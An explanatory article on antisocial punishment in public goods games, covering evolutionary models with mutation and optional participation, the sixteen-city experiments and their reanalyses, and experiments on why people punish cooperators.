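# Antisocial punishment in evolutionary public goods games: why punishers of cooperators persist and what mutation does

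## What is antisocial punishment, and how do evolutionary models represent it?

Antisocial punishment is the act of giving up some of one's own payoff to harm someone who has contributed to a common good. In laboratory experiments on cooperation, participants can give up some of their earnings to reduce someone else's. They mostly use this option to punish people who contribute little, but they also punish some who contribute a lot. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, define the behaviour as "the sanctioning of people who behave prosocially" and found it in many of the sixteen participant pools they studied around the world.

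Experimenters usually count a punishment as antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Evolutionary models use a cruder rule and count any punishment of a cooperator as antisocial, whoever does the punishing. The same act can therefore be antisocial under one definition and not the other. For example, someone who gave 5 tokens and fines someone who gave 6 is an antisocial punisher by the experimenters' definition, even if the rest of the group gave 20 and regards both as free-riders.

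Antisocial punishment is puzzling because contributions raise the income of everyone in the group, including the punisher. A fine that discourages contributing therefore costs the punisher twice, once to impose it and again when the common pool shrinks. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, note that the behaviour fits neither rational self-interest nor the theory that people punish to sustain cooperation. Economists' models of social preferences, in which players care about things such as fairness as well as their own earnings, also predict that it will not occur.

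### The public goods game

The models start from the public goods game. Each of n players either pays a cost c into a common pool (a cooperator) or pays nothing (a defector). The pool grows by a factor r, and all n players receive equal shares whether they paid or not. If x players cooperate, the payoffs are

$$\pi_C = \frac{rcx}{n} - c, \qquad \pi_D = \frac{rcx}{n}.$$

If four members of a group of five cooperate and one defects, with r = 3 and c = 1, the pool of 4 grows to 12 and each member receives 2.4. The defector keeps all of it, while each cooperator ends with 1.4 after contributing 1. If the defector had contributed too, everyone would have ended with 2. Defecting therefore gains the defector 0.4 and reduces each other member's payoff by 0.6. The defector gains this 0.4 whatever the others do, because each unit contributed returns only r/n = 0.6 to the contributor.

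If one of the four cooperators is also a pro-social punisher, it gives up γ = 0.3 of its own payoff to reduce the defector's by β = 1. The defector's payoff falls from 2.4 to 1.4, the same as that of the three ordinary cooperators. It would have received 2 by contributing, so the punishment is large enough to deter anyone who expects it. But the punisher ends with 1.1, the lowest payoff in the group.

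The three cooperators who left the punishing to someone else are second-order free-riders. They share in the benefits of punishment without giving up any of their own payoff to provide it. If successful behaviour spreads, theirs should replace the punisher's, leaving nobody to restrain the defectors. Salahshour (2021) writes in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* that costly punishment thus runs into "the same problem that it tries to address". The punisher is at a disadvantage only when there are defectors to punish. In a group without any, it earns the same as the other cooperators.

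Antisocial punishment looks even worse for the punisher. At the same rates, a defector who fines all four cooperators pays 1.2, which halves its payoff from 2.4 to 1.2. Each cooperator loses only 1, dropping from 1.4 to 0.4, so the defector's lead over them narrows from 1 to 0.8.

### The option of staying out

In the compulsory game described so far, everyone must take part. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) studies an optional game, in which a player may instead be a loner and receive a fixed payoff σ. Its examples of opting out include collecting mushrooms while others hunt together, or growing potatoes on one's own plot. Only participants share the pool. If only one player wants to take part, there is no game and that player also receives σ.

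The loner's payoff σ must satisfy 0 < σ < (r − 1)c, so loners earn more than members of a group of defectors, who earn nothing, but less than members of a group of cooperators. With r = 3 and c = 1, σ must lie between 0 and 2, and modellers commonly set it to 1.

Loners also change the incentives of those who stay in. If three of five players opt out, each unit contributed to the pool returns 3/2 = 1.5 to the contributor, so a player gains by contributing. This produces a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which defectors outdo cooperators in full groups, loners outdo defectors once defection is common, and cooperators outdo loners once so many players have opted out that the remaining groups are small.

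### How strategies spread

An evolutionary model follows a whole population of such players, typically N = 100, through a very large number of small updates. Each player has a fixed strategy instead of reasoning about what to do, and strategies that earn more tend to spread. The updates usually follow the Moran process. *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (Hauser, Nowak and Rand, 2014) describes a version in which one update runs as follows.

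1. Each player earns a payoff π, the average over the groups of n that could form at random, less all fines and all costs of fining.
2. That payoff becomes a fitness of e^π. A multiplier w on the payoff, the intensity of selection, makes differences in earnings count for more or less.
3. One player becomes the model for imitation, with a probability proportional to fitness. Another, drawn with equal chances for all, gives up its old strategy.
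4. With probability 1 − u the second player copies the first. With probability u, the mutation rate, it picks a strategy at random.

The second step uses an exponential because payoffs often fall below zero when anyone can punish anyone, and the chance of being copied cannot be negative. Hauert and colleagues had used a fitness that rises linearly with payoff. Rand and Nowak switched to the exponential so that they could keep selection strong while allowing every kind of punishment.

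If a single defector enters a population of 99 cooperators, with the parameters above, it always meets four cooperators and earns 2.4, while the cooperators average just under 2. Its chance of being the next model is about 1.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if all fitnesses were equal. When the defector also punishes cooperators, its payoff falls to 1.2. The cooperators still average about 1.9 because they seldom meet it, and its chance of being the next model falls to roughly half a per cent, so a lone antisocial punisher among cooperators is less likely to be copied than if all fitnesses were equal.

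Whether a newcomer's strategy dies out or takes over is partly luck. Its fixation probability, the chance that it ends up as the strategy of the whole population, is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{f_i}},$$

where f_i is the fitness of the newcomer's strategy when i players hold it and g_i is the fitness of the established one. If the two always earn the same, every ratio equals 1, the sum comes to N − 1, and ρ = 1/N. That is neutral drift: the numbers wander at random until one strategy has the whole population. The value 1/N, or 1 per cent in a population of 100, is the benchmark against which *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) sets every other fixation probability. Selection favours a newcomer whose chance is higher and opposes one whose chance is lower.

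Pro-social punishers can be displaced through drift. In a population made up only of them, a cooperator who does not punish earns exactly what they earn, because there are no defectors to punish. Each such newcomer has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. In an online tutorial that accompanies the 2007 study, Hauert (2007) explains that in the compulsory game non-punishing cooperators drift in, defectors then invade, and cooperation is almost impossible to restore.

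The same thing can happen among defectors. In a population of only defectors, one that would punish cooperators never meets any, so it loses no payoff from punishing. Its strategy can spread without having any advantage.

### Mutation as genes, error or experiment

Mutation can be genetic or social. In genetic evolution, strategies are copied through reproduction, and a mutation is a heritable change that gives an offspring a different strategy from its parent. In social learning, strategies are copied through imitation, and Hauser and colleagues write that a mutation may be confusion about the other player's strategy or a deliberate trial of something new. Hauert and colleagues use the word "without implying a genetic cause" for players who experiment blindly with the alternatives.

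The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the plausible mutation rates are very different. Rand and Nowak take low rates to describe genes and the slow evolution of a society's norms, and consider higher rates a better fit for short-term learning. When mutation is rare enough, each mutant spreads to everyone or vanishes before the next appears. In this rare-mutation limit, the population moves between uniform states, and a modeller can calculate how long it spends in each. Hauert and colleagues found in simulations that the approximation still holds at mutation rates of around one over the population size. At higher rates, many strategies coexist, and the behaviour is called exploration dynamics.

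*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* covers laboratory games in which players sometimes changed their move even when all four neighbours were making the same choice as they were, so they had nobody different to imitate. The rate of this exploration fell over time but stayed substantial. But Hauser and colleagues point out that people in many settings avoid strategies that are always inferior, which suggests lower rates. No single value of u clearly represents how much people explore.

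A strategy can therefore be present in a population because it earns more than its rivals, because it earns the same and has drifted in, or because mutation keeps reintroducing it even though it earns less. Counting the punishers of cooperators does not distinguish these cases.

### Writing down every strategy

Rand and Nowak introduced a four-letter code for strategies. The first letter gives the player's move in the game: C for cooperator, D for defector, L for loner. The other three show whether the player punishes (P) or does not punish (N) cooperators, defectors and loners, in that order. C-NPN is the pro-social punisher from the worked example. D-PNN is a defector who punishes cooperators, and L-PNN is a loner who does the same. C-PNN contributes and then punishes everyone else who contributed, including other C-PNN players.

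The optional game has 3 moves and 2 × 2 × 2 punishment rules, which gives 24 strategies. The compulsory game has no loners, so it has only 2 moves and 2 × 2 punishment rules, which gives 8 strategies. By convention, the last letter of each of these 8 is always N. Modellers have used the following sets.

| Game | Set | Strategies | Number | Number that punish cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Restricted | C-NNN, C-NPN, D-NNN | 3 | 0 |
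| Compulsory | Full | All C and D codes ending in N | 8 | 4 |
| Optional | Restricted | C-NNN, C-NPN, D-NNN, L-NNN | 4 | 0 |
| Optional | Loners neither punish nor suffer punishment | The same 8 as in the full compulsory game, and L-NNN | 9 | 4 |
| Optional | Full | All codes | 24 | 12 |

The last column matters because mutants choose their strategies at random from the set. Half of all mutants are willing to punish cooperators when the set is full, and none are when it is restricted. Half is also the share of such players we would expect in a model with the full set if payoffs had no influence, so it is a useful baseline for judging the frequencies a model produces.

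### Why the early models left them out

Early modellers wanted to explain how punishment of free-riders could get started, so they included only the strategies that question seemed to need. They left out punishment of contributors because giving up some of one's own payoff to harm a contributor seemed illogical, or at best unlikely. The omission also had some theoretical support. In older models, which assume an infinite population and no chance events, a strategy that always does worse than another has no important influence and can safely be dropped. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, explain that this reasoning fails in finite populations because a rare or inferior strategy can still open a path from one population state to another.

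They also object that the restricted optional set is biased toward cooperation before selection begins. Two of its four strategies cooperate and only one defects, so players choosing strategies at random would cooperate twice as often as they defect. The full set has eight strategies for each move. Rand and Nowak found that punishment raised cooperation greatly with the restricted set and hardly at all with the full one.

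Hauert and colleagues made a partial exception to this exclusion by trying a variant in which punishers also fined cooperators who failed to punish defectors. This counts as punishing a cooperator under the models' definition, though its purpose is to enforce cooperation. These fines made little difference, because punishers, cooperators and defectors were seldom all present at once when mutation was rare.

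A larger set is not necessarily more realistic. García and Traulsen observe that a loner who sits out a joint hunt may be unable to see who contributed, and so may have no basis for punishing anyone. The set of nine is based on this reasoning. Whether it is suitable depends on the situation the game is meant to describe.

### Spite and retaliation

Biologists often use "punishment" more narrowly than economists do. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, adopt a definition that requires the target to have cheated, the punisher to accept a temporary loss, and the target to then behave better towards the punisher. Harming a cooperator doesn't meet this definition, because a cooperator hasn't cheated. In game theory, the word covers any case where a player gives up some payoff to reduce another player's, whether or not the target deserved it.

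Antisocial punishment may sometimes be spite. In the strict sense that Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) defend in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, an act is spiteful only if it lowers the fitness of both the actor and the victim. If harming the victim benefits the actor overall, for instance by weakening a competitor, the act is selfish. A punisher who gives up 0.3 to impose a fine today is not necessarily spiteful, because the definition depends on the effect over a lifetime. Psychologists use "spite" more loosely, for a wish to see someone else worse off, whether or not acting on it benefits the person in the long run.

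Retaliation means harming someone because they punished you. In a repeated experiment, it is easy to confuse with antisocial punishment, because the people who punish free-riders are often high contributors, so a free-rider who retaliates is often punishing a cooperator. Retaliation cannot occur in the 24-strategy model, because players meet for a single round and can condition a fine only on the target's move in the public goods game, not on whom the target has punished. Rand and Nowak argue that retaliation cannot explain all antisocial punishment among people either. They point to one-shot games and the first round of repeated games, where some participants punish high contributors before anyone has punished them.

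## How often do people punish cooperators, and how does it vary between societies?

Most comparisons between societies rely on one data set. Herrmann and colleagues recruited 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities, from Boston to Muscat, to play the same public goods game for real money. They chose students so that participants would be similar in age and social class, most of them strangers to one another, and would differ mainly in the society they came from.

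The students played by computer in anonymous groups of four. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member (r = 1.6 and n = 4 in the models' notation). If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

Groups usually played ten rounds without punishment and then ten rounds with it. In the punishment rounds, members saw one another's contributions and could assign each of the others up to 10 deduction points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Everyone decided at the same time, and nobody learned who had punished them. The same four people stayed together, but Rand and Nowak note that the experimenters shuffled the members' identities between rounds, so nobody could track a particular person across rounds.

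### Sixteen cities compared

Participants punished free-riders to a similar degree in every city, and the differences between cities were only weakly significant (p = 0.059). In Boston, for example, they spent an average of 0.96 tokens on fining someone who had contributed up to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens on someone who had contributed 11 to 20 less. Antisocial punishment varied far more, from rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham to heavy in Riyadh, Athens and Muscat.

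The table orders the pools from least to most antisocial punishment. Contributions are averages over ten rounds, out of a possible 20. The numbers of participants come from *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment* (Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni, 2019), a reanalysis of the data. The last column covers only the first round with punishment and is derived from regressions by Rand and Nowak. It shows the odds that participants fined someone who had given at least as much as they had, divided by the odds that they fined someone who had given less. A value of 1 means that the two were equally likely.

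| Pool | Participants | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | First-round odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 56 | 9.3 | 18.0 | 0.02 |
| Melbourne | 40 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 0.04 |
| Nottingham | 56 | 6.9 | 15.0 | 0.01 |
| St. Gallen | 96 | 10.1 | 16.7 | 0.06 |
| Chengdu | 96 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 0.11 |
| Zurich | 92 | 9.3 | 16.2 | 0.11 |
| Bonn | 60 | 9.2 | 14.5 | 0.04 |
| Copenhagen | 68 | 11.5 | 17.7 | 0.04 |
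| Dnipropetrovsk | 44 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 0.52 |
| Seoul | 84 | 7.9 | 14.7 | 0.07 |
| Istanbul | 64 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 0.23 |
| Minsk | 68 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 1.09 |
| Samara | 152 | 9.7 | 11.7 | 0.63 |
| Riyadh | 48 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Athens | 44 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 0.21 |
| Muscat | 52 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 1.46 |

Contributions without punishment poorly predicted contributions once participants could fine each other. Students in Copenhagen, Dnipropetrovsk and Muscat all contributed an average of between 10 and 11.5 tokens without punishment. With punishment, the average rose to 17.7 in Copenhagen but hardly changed in the other two cities. Melbourne had the lowest average without punishment, and it nearly tripled when punishment was allowed.

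Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment led to an at least weakly significant increase in contributions in eleven participant pools and no significant change in the other five. In two of those five, Athens and Riyadh, participants contributed slightly less with punishment than without it. Earlier experiments with comparable fixed groups in the United States and western Europe had always found an increase.

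Pools with more antisocial punishment contributed less (a rank correlation of −0.90 across the sixteen pools), and the option to punish raised their contributions less (−0.76). Herrmann and colleagues also compared 273 individual groups, controlling for how much each group contributed in the first round and how much its members punished free-riders. Each extra point of average antisocial punishment in a group was associated with contributions 2.2 tokens lower in the later rounds. When they compared only groups from the same city, the figure fell to 1.3 but remained highly significant, so differences between cities cannot explain the whole association.

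Antisocial punishment can discourage people from contributing, and free-riders' reactions to fines also varied between cities. Fu and Putterman estimated both effects in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*. For each token that a higher contributor spent on fining them, participants in Boston raised their next contribution by 1.6 tokens, and participants in Muscat by less than 0.4. For each token of antisocial punishment they received, participants lowered their next contribution by 0.9 tokens in Dnipropetrovsk and Bonn and by 0.4 in Muscat, with no clear change in Boston. Few of the students in Bonn ever received such a fine.

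Part of this drop would have happened anyway, since the highest contributor in a group tends to contribute less in the next round and the lowest tends to contribute more. After controlling for a participant's rank in the group, Fu and Putterman still found that, across all the pools, contributions fell by about 0.15 tokens for each token of antisocial punishment.

### The first round

Rand and Nowak looked only at the first round of punishment, to exclude retaliation. They asked whether participants in each pool were more likely to fine someone if that person had contributed less than they had.

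In eleven pools, participants were significantly more likely to fine lower contributors than equal or higher ones. Rand and Nowak found no significant difference in Riyadh, Dnipropetrovsk, Minsk, Samara and Muscat, and they conclude that antisocial punishment was as common there as punishment of free-riders. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because in Riyadh, Dnipropetrovsk and Samara the odds of fining an equal or higher contributor were about half to two thirds of the odds of fining a lower one, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09. Riyadh and Dnipropetrovsk also had fewer than fifty participants each, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. Participants were at least as ready to fine equal or higher contributors as lower ones only in Minsk and Muscat.

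Athens is not among the five, although over all ten rounds it had more antisocial punishment than any pool except Muscat. In the first round, the odds of its students fining a lower contributor were about five times the odds of their fining anyone else. Much of the antisocial punishment in Athens therefore seems to have developed after the first round, when students could retaliate and contributions were already low.

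In the first round, each extra token a participant contributed lowered their odds of punishing an equal or higher contributor by about 9 per cent. This fits the idea that free-riders attack cooperators, but it partly results from how antisocial punishment is defined. Someone who gave nothing can punish antisocially by fining anyone, while someone who gave all 20 tokens can do so only by fining another person who gave all 20.

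First-round fines may still be pre-emptive retaliation if free-riders expect high contributors to punish them. The next section covers this and other motives.

### Punishing equals and punishing cooperators

Herrmann and colleagues also count a fine as antisocial when the punisher and the target contributed the same amount. If both contributed nothing, the fine is pro-social punishment of a defector in the evolutionary models.

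Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the same data to test whether people who contribute more in absolute terms receive more or less punishment. In fourteen of the sixteen cities they received less, generally by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens for each additional token contributed. In the other two, Riyadh and Muscat, contributions made no significant difference.

Andrews's online appendix breaks the decisions down by how much the punisher and the target had each contributed. Across all the cities combined, any given group member fined people who gave nothing about 50 per cent of the time and people who gave all 20 tokens about 6 per cent of the time. The next table gives the same rates for six cultural areas. Its last column shows how often someone who had given nothing fined someone who had given everything, the clearest case of a defector punishing a cooperator.

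| Cultural area | Fined a person who gave nothing | Fined a person who gave everything | Gave nothing and fined a person who gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking (Boston, Melbourne, Nottingham) | 61% | 3% | 5% of 74 cases |
| Protestant Europe (Bonn, Copenhagen, St. Gallen, Zurich) | 57% | 4% | 11% of 141 |
| Confucian (Chengdu, Seoul) | 69% | 5% | 13% of 56 |
| Orthodox or ex-communist (Dnipropetrovsk, Minsk, Samara) | 57% | 11% | 20% of 110 |
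| Southern Europe (Athens, Istanbul) | 44% | 7% | 0% of 13 |
| Arabic-speaking (Muscat, Riyadh) | 35% | 35% | 37% of 51 |

Participants in Muscat and Riyadh fined people who had given everything exactly as often as people who had given nothing. Even those who had contributed all 20 tokens fined other full contributors in a third of cases, compared with 2 to 4 per cent in every other area.

Athens and Istanbul look quite different from their place in the first table because a large part of what the experimenters count as antisocial punishment there was not aimed at cooperators in the models' sense. Few people in these cities contributed the full amount, and those who contributed nothing mostly punished one another. They spent a total of about 390 tokens fining others who had given nothing, and about 44 fining people who had given 10 or more.

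The pools still rank similarly under another definition that Fu and Putterman tried, which compares the target's contribution with the group's average instead of with the punisher's. A fine by one low contributor on another then no longer counts as punishing a high contributor, even if the target gave slightly more. The share of punishment aimed at high contributors by this definition correlated at 0.93 with the antisocial share, and pools with more of it again had lower contributions. Low contributors' punishment of other low contributors who gave slightly more was also more common in the eight more antisocial pools, whose members used 28.5 per cent of their opportunities for it, against 16.5 per cent in the other eight.

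The same average rate of punishment can result from a few people punishing cooperators often or many doing so occasionally. Bruhin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorts participants into types according to their thirty punishment decisions each, and two types described the data best. About 65 per cent of participants punished only free-riders. The other 35 per cent punished both free-riders and people who had contributed more than they themselves had, and the larger the gap, the more heavily they punished these higher contributors. This second type made up 59 per cent of participants in the Arabic-speaking pools and 44 per cent in the Orthodox or ex-communist ones, compared with roughly a fifth in the English-speaking, Protestant European and Confucian pools.

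Southern Europe was an exception, ranking second in spending on antisocial punishment although only 24 per cent of its participants belonged to the type that punishes higher contributors. This would be expected if much of the spending went on fining people who contributed the same amount as the punisher, as Andrews's figures indicate, because the model identifies the type by how people respond to someone who gave more.

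Groups made up only of people who also punished higher contributors earned 15.0 tokens per member per round, while groups with none of them earned 25.5. Bruhin and colleagues describe the types as a powerful predictor of earnings, but they sorted participants using the same fines that reduced those earnings, which accounts for some of the relationship. Their evidence that the types are stable is more persuasive. When they classified the first five and last five rounds separately, 76 per cent of participants were assigned the same type both times.

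### One-shot games in Russia

All the evidence so far comes from students in repeated games. Rand and Nowak cite one-shot games from two studies by Simon Gächter and Benedikt Herrmann (2009 and 2011).

The Russian experiments cover a much wider range of people. Gächter and Herrmann recruited 566 people, most of them in and around Kursk, some 400 miles south of Moscow, for *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite* (2006), an early version of *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (2011). The design separated people in their teens and twenties from those aged 30 or more, who had grown up under communism, and city residents from villagers. Participants played in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.5 on each token contributed. As usual, each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. Participants played one round with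 punishment and one without, in varying order, and heard about the second game only after finishing the first.

Gächter and Herrmann compared how much participants spent on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had (antisocial punishment) with how much they spent on punishing people who had contributed less. Antisocial spending was 78 per cent of the other spending among older city residents, 39 per cent among young city residents, and 23 per cent among students in an earlier experiment in Zurich. The Zurich figure is not exactly comparable because those students had played several rounds, with new partners each time.

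The option to punish did not raise contributions in any of the four Russian samples, and among older city residents contributions were lower with it. Earnings in the Russian samples were between 29 per cent (young city residents) and 45 per cent (older villagers) lower than in the game without punishment, compared with 14 per cent lower in Zurich.

These results show that antisocial punishment is not peculiar to students, since students and other young people in Kursk did less of it than older people. It also does not require a long game in which grievances build up.

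### Law, civic norms and democracy

Herrmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in two national measures of the societies their participants came from. The first, norms of civic cooperation, comes from the World Values Survey, in which residents say whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport are ever justified. The second, an index of the rule of law, combines indicators of how far people trust and obey the rules of their society, including the quality of the police and the courts.

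Participants punished antisocially more in countries with weaker civic norms or a weaker rule of law. Both associations held when the two measures were in the same regression, where moving from the lowest to the highest country score on either one reduced the estimated inclination to punish antisocially by about 2 deduction points. This is not the change in the average number of points deducted, because most decisions were not to punish and the regression treats those zeros as a floor. Participants also punished free-riders more harshly in countries with stronger civic norms, but the rule of law was not significantly associated with punishment of free-riders.

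In their interpretation, people who disapprove of free-riding have no reason to punish someone for contributing, and people who trust the courts and the police learn to shun revenge. If so, informal punishment works best where formal institutions already work, and is a poor substitute for institutions that don't. Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) add that cultural background substantially influences cooperation beyond the differences between individuals and between groups, especially when people can punish.

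The statistical support for this explanation is weaker than the significance levels suggest. The regressions of antisocial punishment use some 20,000 decisions, but each country has only one score for civic norms and one for the rule of law, and the sixteen pools come from fifteen countries, since Zurich and St. Gallen are both Swiss. Herrmann and colleagues calculated their standard errors by treating each group of four as independent. This accounts for how group members influence one another, but not for anything else that groups in the same city share, such as how local students heard about the experiment.

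Sixteen data points are also too few to separate overlapping explanations. Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment was strongly related to a measure of collectivism, and Rand and Nowak mention that it was lower in richer countries. Rich countries also tend to be individualist and law-abiding, so each of these measures may be a proxy for another. As Rand and Nowak warn, the pools are not a random sample of the world's cultures, so the proportion of pools with heavy antisocial punishment can't be used to estimate the proportion of societies that have it.

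Democracy is another possible explanation for the differences between societies. *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* (Yong, 2008) describes a commentary by the economist Herbert Gintis, who observed that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment also rank highly for civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. Yong objects that China scores poorly on all three. Students in Chengdu engaged in less antisocial punishment than those in Zurich, Bonn or Copenhagen, and the option to punish raised their contributions from 8.0 to 13.9 tokens. One exception doesn't refute the tendency, but it weakens the evidence considerably because so few countries were studied.

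Comparisons within a country are a better test of national explanations, because everyone lives under the same laws. Older and younger residents of the Kursk area shared courts, police and a government, but the older ones spent twice as much on antisocial punishment, relative to what they spent on punishing free-riders. Gächter and Herrmann also found that highly educated people and members of voluntary civic organisations were more likely to punish antisocially, which is the opposite of what one would expect if civic-mindedness restrained the behaviour.

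Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2019), in *Bringing together “old” and “new” ways of solving social dilemmas?*, found a similar gap in punishment between two communities living in the same towns. They had 320 people from five small towns in southern Spain play a one-shot game with punishment. Some were Gitanos, members of Spain's Romani minority, and the rest belonged to the majority population. In groups drawn from a single community, members of the majority commonly punished and Gitanos hardly did, although both contributed similar amounts. In mixed groups, Gitanos punished more and members of the majority punished less, so the difference vanished. These figures cover punishment of every kind, so they do not show how much of it was antisocial.

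Group membership might also explain some of the variation between countries. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* proposes that people are less likely to punish a cooperator they see as one of their own, and that this sense of belonging may vary with economic and political conditions. Herrmann and colleagues also consider whether students from collectivist societies saw the strangers in their group as outsiders. However, knowing one another does not seem to be enough. The older Russian villagers knew an average of 43 per cent of the other people at their session, but they still lost a larger share of their earnings than any other sample.

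There is less new evidence for the pattern across countries than the number of publications suggests. Herrmann and colleagues made their data public in 2017, and the analyses by Fu and Putterman, Bruhin and colleagues, and Andrews all use the same 1,120 students. These analyses confirm that the differences between participant pools do not depend on one definition or statistical method, but they cannot show that new participants in the same cities would behave the same way.

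A later set of one-shot experiments recruited new participants in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. People contributed less in Morocco and Turkey, mainly because they expected others to contribute less, but they punished in much the same way in all four countries. This counts against a simple division between Western and other societies. However, the experiments did not include Oman, Saudi Arabia or Belarus, where the earlier results were most striking, so punishment there might still differ.

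The direction of cause is also uncertain. Weak institutions may teach people to punish cooperators, but punishing cooperators may also make it hard for a population to build strong institutions. Low cooperation could also come first. In the sixteen cities, pools that later punished more antisocially tended to contribute less in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had experienced a fine (a rank correlation of −0.78). Rand and Nowak's model also links low cooperation to antisocial punishment, and they suggest that weak law matters because corruption reduces what people gain from contributing to public projects. Laboratory experiments can test the effect of low cooperation more directly than comparisons of countries, because they can vary how common cooperation is within the same population.

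## What moves people to punish cooperators?

Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) varied how common cooperation was in two online experiments, reported in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*. In both, people who had defected were more inclined to punish a cooperator when cooperation was common. If low cooperation itself led people to punish cooperators, we would expect them to do so more when most of the people they met defected.

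The 544 participants in the first experiment and 495 in the second played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict as the public goods game. If both players cooperated, each gained 10 points, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 and the cooperator lost 10. Participants played each round with a new partner and could then give up 1, 2 or 3 points to take 10, 20 or 30 points from that partner. The partners were computer programs that cooperated 60 per cent of the time for about half of the participants and 40 per cent of the time for the rest. Participants knew from the instructions which choice most partners would make.

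### Conformity

Philippsen and colleagues tested the idea that people punish unusual behavior to enforce conformity. If so, a cooperator among defectors should attract as much punishment as a defector among cooperators. Participants did punish defectors more when defection was unusual, as the idea predicts, but they punished cooperators less when cooperation was unusual. They were also far more likely to punish defection when most partners cooperated than to punish cooperation when most partners defected. Enforcing conformity therefore can't be the main reason for punishing cooperators, at least between pairs of strangers.

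The change in antisocial punishment was tiny in both experiments (effect sizes of 0.03 and 0.02, on a scale where 0.1 conventionally counts as small). In the first experiment, the programs always fined a participant who defected while they cooperated, so some participants may have been retaliating for a fine they expected. But the difference remained in the second experiment, where the programs could not punish at all, so fear of a fine does not explain it.

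### The conflict with the comparison of societies

Across the sixteen participant pools, however, antisocial punishment was more common where people contributed less. Philippsen and colleagues point out that antisocial punishment may cause low cooperation in those pools rather than result from it. Contributions already differed before anyone was fined, so any such effect would have to come from what the students had learned to expect outside the laboratory.

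Part of the conflict comes from how the two studies count. Philippsen and colleagues separate antisocial punishment proper, with probability P, from a general readiness to punish anyone, with probability b. A participant who has defected then punishes a cooperating partner with probability

$$P + (1 - P)\,b.$$

The estimate of b comes from participants who punished after both players had cooperated. Herrmann and colleagues would count this punishment as antisocial because both players had contributed equally. In the second experiment, b was higher when most partners defected, possibly because participants were venting their frustration. So one kind of punishment of cooperators, the indiscriminate kind, did become more common as cooperation became rarer. It also stood out in Muscat and Riyadh, where even full contributors often fined one another.

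The experiments also changed only whom people met, not the norms they had grown up with. In a society that values cooperation, defectors may feel more pressure when surrounded by cooperators. A society with weaker norms may still have more people willing to punish a cooperator, however common cooperation is.

### Looking bad by comparison

Philippsen and colleagues suggest that someone who defects against a cooperator feels embarrassed, especially when most others cooperate, and punishes the cooperator as a result. Pleasant and Barclay (2018), in *Why hate the good guy*, propose a more strategic version of this idea. People prefer generous partners, so someone who wants to be chosen can either become more generous or punish generous rivals to make them less generous.

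The Association for Psychological Science's *"You're Making Us Look Bad!"* describes an experiment in which groups of four played five rounds of a public goods game that doubled contributions. Members could anonymously pay $1 to take $3 from someone else. Half the groups also had an observer, who saw what everyone gave and chose one member each round for a second game. The observer could then entrust money to that player, who could earn extra from it.

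Pleasant and Barclay report in *Why we sometimes hate the good guy* (The Conversation) that the best cooperators received five times as much punishment when players competed to be chosen by an observer. Contributions rose from round to round in groups without an observer but not in groups with one, even though the observed players had an extra reason to look generous. Differences in contributions, confusion about the rules and retaliation for earlier fines did not explain the extra punishment.

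This is the clearest evidence that people punish cooperators for a purpose and that the punishment can achieve it. It does not show that the same purpose explains antisocial punishment in other experiments, where nobody chooses a partner. If it did, participants in those experiments would have to be acting on a habit from ordinary life, where looking worse than others has consequences.

*New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment* (Cheung, 2012) found that low contributors who punished antisocially did not single out high contributors. The 123 participants, at an Australian university, played once in groups of three, with four possible contributions. Each decided how much to fine the other two for each of the ten combinations of contributions those two could make, so the experiment shows how the same person would treat a generous and a less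 generous member. If the aim were to stop generous people from standing out, the fines should have fallen mainly on the most generous.

Bruhin and colleagues found the reverse in the sixteen cities, where people who punished higher contributors fined them more heavily the more they had given. The setting may explain the difference, because Cheung's participants made all their decisions before learning what anyone else had done. They had not yet seen anyone give more than they did, and nobody had fined them.

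### Revenge

The antisocial punishers in Cheung's study expected to be fined themselves. This supports the suggestion that people who punish cooperators before receiving any fine are taking revenge in advance. Everyone punished at the same time, so their fines could repay the ones they expected but not prevent them.

Revenge for fines is hard to observe in the usual design because participants don't learn who fined them. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), the working paper behind *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), added a stage to each round. In this stage, participants who had been fined, most of them low contributors, learned who had fined them and could punish those people in return, while nobody else could punish.

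Most people did not take the opportunity to retaliate. Counter-fines followed 25 per cent of the 136 fines in groups that re-formed every round and 30 per cent of the 91 fines in groups that stayed together. When members of the fixed groups retaliated, they assigned more points than they had received in 41 per cent of cases and the same number in 44 per cent.

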